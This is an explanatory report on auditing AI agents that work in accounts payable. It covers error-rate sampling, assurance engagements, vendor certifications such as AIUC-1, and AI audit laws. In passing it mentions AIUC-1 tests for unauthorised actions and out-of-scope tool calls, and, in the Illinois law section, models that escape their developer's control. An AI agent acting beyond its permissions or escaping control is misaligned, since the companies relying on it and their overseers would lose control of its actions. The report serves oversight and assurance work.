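Auditors could apply the existing rules by treating the agent like a fallible employee. The company would limit the agent's authority, supervise it and sample its work, as with a new clerk. AS 2315 already covers people who make mistakes at some rate, so the auditor wouldn't need a new kind of test.

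The comparison is weaker when a control depends on several people acting independently. For example, companies prevent fraud by having one person enter a supplier and another approve the payment. KPMG warns that if two agents do these jobs using the same model, a single flaw can affect both, whereas people with different views naturally check one another. An auditor who counted the agents as two employees would be relying on a safeguard that might not exist.

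A company can also surround the agent with fixed controls and have the auditor test only those. If ordinary code compares every posted total with the invoice and the purchase order, the auditor can rely on that code for the amounts, even if the agent is inconsistent. This approach is cheap and convincing where it applies, but companies buy agents largely to make decisions that fixed code can't check.

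Critics argue that the rules themselves depend on people. In a preprint on the act, Li writes that the rules assume that people design, operate and monitor controls, that someone can identify who operated them, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. Li argues that agents break these assumptions in six ways, and that a chief executive's certification means less when it depends on decisions nobody can explain or reconstruct. He proposes agent-specific additions to COSO's framework.

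Compliance Week similarly argues that existing procedures assume an investigator can find the person responsible when a control fails and ask for an explanation. Corporate Compliance Insights distinguishes AI that helps someone make a decision from AI whose output goes into the records that an executive certifies. It argues that most finance teams configure both the same way, although the second needs quite different oversight.

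A company can answer part of this criticism by keeping a good log, which lets an auditor reconstruct what the agent did, and by naming a person who is responsible for the agent. The log can't show why the agent chose a particular account, but an auditor can't observe a clerk's reasoning directly either. The auditor can question the clerk, although people's explanations of their own mistakes are not always reliable.

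The remaining disagreement is about whether an executive can have reasonable assurance about a process based only on its measured results. For routine invoices, a well-measured error rate is arguably better evidence than a clerk's explanation, and few companies have measured their clerks this carefully. The critics' concern is much stronger for rare and severe errors, because the measured rate provides very little evidence about them and executives have to rely on limits outside the agent.

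Some testing has to change, whichever side is right. Deloitte considers COSO's guidance an extension of the existing framework, but still expects auditors and managers to move from checks at a single point in time to continuous monitoring. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they have changed how they test controls that behave inconsistently, or still only follow one transaction through the process. PwC also suggests picking a random transaction and trying to reconstruct everything the agents did across all the systems involved.

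### What regulators have done

US regulators have so far concentrated on auditors' own use of technology. The PCAOB (2024) amended its standards in June 2024 to cover auditors who use software to analyse electronic data. CalCPA, the California society of accountants, points out that the amendments don't specifically address AI.

The board has since come under pressure to do more. Christina Ho, a board member, said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the subject in a letter dated 15 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*).

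In July 2026, the PCAOB appointed a 12-member council to advise it on inspecting audit firms. Automation and AI are among the council's three subjects, according to a September bulletin from the Center for Audit Quality (2026). The board also updated its plans for new standards at the start of October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*). Advice on inspections and plans for future standards don't change how an auditor should test an agent today.

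Outside the US, many countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its January 2026 newsletter included an item on the board's "focus on technology", according to a February bulletin from the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

### Which audit methods an operator can use

Until the standards become more specific, a company that operates an agent has to choose among the existing methods itself. For the accounts-payable company, the choice could look like this:

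| Audit method | Does it carry over? | Use for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a control directly | Yes | Check the agent's logged steps as well as its entries |
| Testing fixed code once | Yes, for the code around the agent | Attempt a forbidden action and a payment above the cap |
| Looking into the cause of each deviation | Yes | Search the log for other changes with the same cause |
| Setting a tolerable rate | With changes | Base it on the harm from each class of error, usually far below 5% |
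| Testing general IT controls | With changes | Include the model, the instructions and the documents the agent uses |
| Relying on last year's test | With changes | Carry forward only an error rate, and only if the model, instructions and kinds of invoices are the same |
| Materiality | With changes | Use it for the accounts, with separate limits for harm to suppliers and staff |
| Testing one instance of the agent's judgement | No | One clean result leaves an upper bound of 95% |
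| Customary samples of 25 or 60 | No | Calculate the sample size from the company's own tolerable rate |
| Opinion on controls at year-end | No | Report an error rate for each period |

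## What an assurance report on an AI agent can say

The accounts-payable company has measured its agent's errors for its own use. A supplier or lender may also want to rely on the result, but has little reason to trust a company's figures about its own software. The company can therefore pay for assurance, in which an independent accountant, called the practitioner, examines the figures and reports a conclusion.

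### What the practitioner needs

Someone at the company, such as the finance director, must first take responsibility for a statement about the agent. The statement must cover a defined set of changes, such as the 250,000 the agent made over five weeks, of which staff checked 1,500 and found three errors. A statement about "our AI agent" is too vague, because the agent may do other work that nobody has sampled.

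The practitioner also needs criteria, meaning rules that another accountant would apply in the same way when judging the subject. The company's definition sheet can serve as the criteria if everyone who receives the report also receives the sheet. Otherwise readers won't know, for example, that the company counts skipped steps separately from errors.

The practitioner needs enough evidence to support the conclusion. With the recorded seed, the practitioner can redraw the sample in minutes, but testing the staff's judgement takes much longer. Suppose the practitioner recodes 100 of the 1,497 changes that staff marked as right, and agrees with all of them. There could still be about 40 missed errors among the 1,497, many more than the three that staff found. Planting errors in the copies that staff check is a more efficient way to test their judgement.

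Finally, the practitioner must be independent. Someone who helped build the agent, or whose fee depends on the result, can't give assurance on it.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

The international standard ISAE 3000 covers two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. The US attestation standards call the corresponding engagements an examination and a review. They also cover agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out specified steps and reports the findings without an opinion. For the accounts-payable agent, the reports could read like this:

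| Engagement | Assurance | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Reasonable (high but not absolute) | "In our opinion, management's statement about the agent's error rate is fair in all material respects." |
| Review | Limited | "We are not aware of any material change that management's statement needs." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | None | "We redrew the sample from the recorded seed and obtained the same 1,500 changes. We recoded 100 of them and agreed with staff on all 100." |

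The Center for Audit Quality (2022) told the PCAOB that the public often misunderstands limited assurance and may assume that a review is as thorough as an examination. Readers may also not realise that agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. Even a contract that requires an "audit" may lead only to agreed-upon procedures, if the parties agree that these are enough. Agreed-upon procedures are the most common of the three engagements in the US. In data from June 2022, 3,331 accounting firms reported performing them, compared with 855 for examinations and 400 for reviews.

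Agreed-upon procedures can be useful for an error rate because a reader who knows how the company drew its sample, how many changes staff checked and how many errors they found can calculate the upper bound without relying on anyone's opinion. An examination is better for readers who can't judge the method themselves.

Reasonable assurance has no fixed percentage and is separate from the 95% confidence of the bound. The 95% confidence allows for the chance that the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. The practitioner's work addresses other problems, such as an incomplete list or careless checkers. The company and the practitioner have to agree on what "material" means for an error rate. They might decide that a bound is materially wrong if it is too low by more than 0.1 percentage points.

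### What existing reports and certificates cover

A vendor that sells an agent may already have one or more of these documents:

| Document | Does it test an error rate? | Period | Does it cover the customer's own prompts, data and permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | No, it tests the vendor's controls | A stated past period, if it tests how the controls operated | No |
| SOC 2 report | No, it tests the vendor's controls | As for SOC 1 | No |
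| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No, it assesses how an organisation manages AI | Three years, with annual surveillance | No, if the vendor holds it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | It tests the agent, but sets no maximum error rate | Annual audit, with tests at least every three months | Only if the certified scope includes them |

SOC 1 reports cover a service provider's controls that affect its clients' financial statements, and are written for the clients' auditors. SOC 2 reports cover controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Suppose a practitioner tests 25 of a vendor's software updates and finds that one lacked approval. This is evidence about how the vendor manages updates, but not about how many invoices the agent miscoded. Processing integrity is the category most relevant to the company's question, since it concerns whether a system processes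 data completely and accurately. But a vendor can leave it out of a SOC 2 report, and even when it is included, the practitioner tests controls rather than measuring the agent's error rate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the main audit takes from three to more than nine days, during which auditors review documents and meet staff. A company whose agent gets 2% of changes wrong could presumably earn certification if it managed the problem through sound procedures.

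AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the only one of the four that tests how an agent behaves. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, the standard requires outside experts to test at least every three months for hallucinations (outputs the model has made up) and improper tool calls. The tool-call test looks for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. An agent that wrongly records a client dinner as a travel expense does none of these things, so it could pass that test.

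The tests also use adversarial scenarios rather than a random sample of the agent's work. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 scenarios. If an agent handled all 5,000 correctly, the rule of three would suggest an error rate of at most 0.06%, but that bound would apply only to scenarios drawn in the same way, not to ordinary invoices.

AIUC-1 also requires someone to approve certain changes to the system, and gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example. That threshold would be far too loose for accounts payable. If accuracy fell by 9%, from 99.8% to about 91%, the agent's wrong changes would rise from 100 a week to about 4,600. The standard is more useful for limiting damage, because its recommended controls include caps on transactions.

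AIUC has several roles in AIUC-1 certification. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that AIUC helps a vendor find and fix gaps, then tests the agent before the auditor makes the final assessment. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave their paying clients ratings that proved too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

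Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### When the vendor builds on another company's model

Suppose the accounts-payable company buys its agent from a vendor, which builds it on a third company's model. The PCAOB's AS 2201 treats a service provider's work as part of the customer's internal control if the service is part of the customer's information system. The accounts-payable company's auditor therefore has to understand the relevant controls at both that company and the vendor, and get evidence that they work.

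The auditor can get this evidence from a report on the vendor's controls, from tests at the vendor, or from tests of how the company supervises the vendor. One of the standard's examples of supervision is the customer's "independent re-performance of selected items processed by the service organization". The company already does this when its staff recode 300 changes a week without seeing the agent's answers.

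A report on the vendor's controls is evidence that they worked only if it is a type 2 report, meaning that the practitioner tested the controls in operation. A type 1 report covers only their design and whether they were in place. The auditor has to compare the report's period and scope with what the company needs. If the report relies on the vendor's customers to operate some controls, such as restricting who can edit the agent's instructions, the auditor must check that the company does so.

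Suppose the vendor's report covers January to September and the company's financial year ends in December. The agent makes about 650,000 changes in the three months the report doesn't cover. The auditor has to ask the company's managers whether they know of any changes at the vendor since September, such as new contract terms or errors in its processing. If the model's provider altered the model in November without telling anyone, the managers may have nothing to report.

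AS 2201's paragraphs on service providers do not cover a service provider's own suppliers. A SOC report can include a supplier's controls or leave them out. If the vendor's report leaves out the model provider, the company needs separate evidence about the model provider's controls. The model provider may have its own SOC 2 report, but that would not show whether a new version of the model codes invoices differently.

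AIUC acknowledged a similar limit when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate can't show that a customer has configured an agent properly. The customer's own random sample avoids much of this problem because every sampled change has passed through the model, the vendor's software and the customer's settings. The sample measures how often the three together produce a wrong result, but it doesn't show which company caused it. To learn about later versions, the customer still needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce them, including new versions of the underlying model.

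### A defensible statement and an overclaimed one

The company's finance director could make this statement about the five weeks of checks:

> From 31 August to 4 October 2026, our accounts-payable agent (model release 7.2, prompt version 31) made 250,000 changes to our ledger, supplier records and bank reconciliations. Our staff checked a random 1,500 against the attached definition sheet and found three errors, two minor and one serious. In a separate test, they caught 32 of 40 planted errors. Allowing for errors they may have missed, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.91%, or about 2,270 wrong changes. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. The sample included only six edits to bank details, too few for a separate conclusion. We have not assessed invoices the agent failed to process, steps it skipped, its resistance to deliberate attacks, or any later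 period.

The marketing department might prefer a shorter version:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that our AI agent handles accounts payable with 99.8% accuracy.

| | Defensible statement | Overclaimed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 250,000 recorded changes | All of accounts payable, including work the agent missed |
| Period | Five weeks, with dates | No dates, so readers will assume it is still true |
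| Version | Names the model release and prompt version | "Our AI agent", whatever version is running |
| Definition of error | Attached definition sheet | "Accuracy", with no definition |
| Confidence | An upper bound at 95% | Only the estimate, with no bound |
| Checker accuracy | 32 of 40 planted errors, reflected in the bound | Assumes that staff caught every error |
| Exclusions | Listed | None |

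Even as an estimate, 99.8% is slightly too high. If staff catch 80% of errors, the estimated error rate is 0.2% ÷ 0.8, or 0.25%.

The defensible bound is higher than the 0.52% from the same sample because it allows for two uncertainties. The company splits the permitted 5% between them and calculates each at 97.5% confidence. The rate of errors that its staff would catch is then at most 0.583%, and they catch at least 64.3% of errors:

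0.583% ÷ 0.643 = 0.91%

If staff had caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate would still be 80%, but the bound would fall to 0.79%.

The word "auditors" in the second statement can also mislead. If the practitioner only carried out agreed-upon procedures, nobody gave an opinion on the error rate.

### How quickly the statement goes out of date

If the practitioner takes eight weeks to finish the report, the agent will make another 400,000 changes in that time, more than the statement covers. It makes about 650,000 changes between two quarterly AIUC-1 tests and 7.8 million during the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

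An update to the model or the prompts can make the statement outdated even sooner. AIUC then prefers to reassess only the affected parts, if the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. This is hard to show for a prompt change, because one edit can affect how the agent handles every kind of invoice.

Frequent updates limit how many checks the company can run on one version of the model. At 300 checks a week, it needs five weeks to reach 1,500. If the vendor updates the model every four weeks, the company has to either raise the number of weekly checks to 375 or report an average across versions and label it as one.

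The company could include an expiry condition in the report, such as "not evidence about changes made after 4 October 2026 or by another version". It could also publish the number of checks and errors each week, so that readers who rely on the agent can see whether its record is getting worse.

### What AI audit laws require

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in 2026, requires some AI developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the act's safety rules. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

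Those rules concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. The audit clause does not require anyone to measure how often a deployed agent makes mistakes, and it doesn't apply to a company that only uses an agent. The published audit of a model provider therefore won't contain an error rate for the accounts-payable company's invoices.

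In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license organisations to audit large developers. A new Virginia law calls for officials to study a similar arrangement.

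Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to covering operational errors. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but most accounts-payable agents are probably not high-risk under the Act.

Companies can still adopt rules from the Illinois law when they commission a report. Under that law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also describe its method and the information it reviewed.

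### Tying payment to the error rate

Insurance for AI agents exists, but there is little public evidence that insurers base payments on measured error rates. Zeltser mentions the insurance that AIUC sells but doesn't describe a term linking payments to error rates. AIUC-1 refers to insurance in its guidance on responding to hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. Such insurance would pay based on a loss, which can occur at any error rate.

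A company could write an error limit into its contract with the vendor. Suppose the vendor promises an error rate of at most 0.5% and agrees to refund part of its fee if it breaks the promise. Staff check 1,500 random changes. At 95% confidence, two errors or fewer show that the vendor kept the promise, while 13 or more show that it broke it. Any number from three to 12 is inconclusive, so the contract has to state how many errors trigger the refund:

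| Errors that trigger a refund | Chance of a refund at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of a refund at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 58% | Almost 100% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 98% |
| 13 or more | Almost 0% | 73% |

A trigger of three would usually penalise a vendor whose agent is well within the limit, while a trigger of 13 would let a vendor whose agent has twice the permitted error rate keep its full fee about a quarter of the time. Eight is a reasonable compromise, although an agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would trigger a refund nearly half the time.

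The company gains from finding errors and the vendor gains from disputing them, so they need an adjudicator both accept. The contract should also define what counts as an error and exclude mistakes the company caused, for instance by giving the agent an outdated accounting manual.
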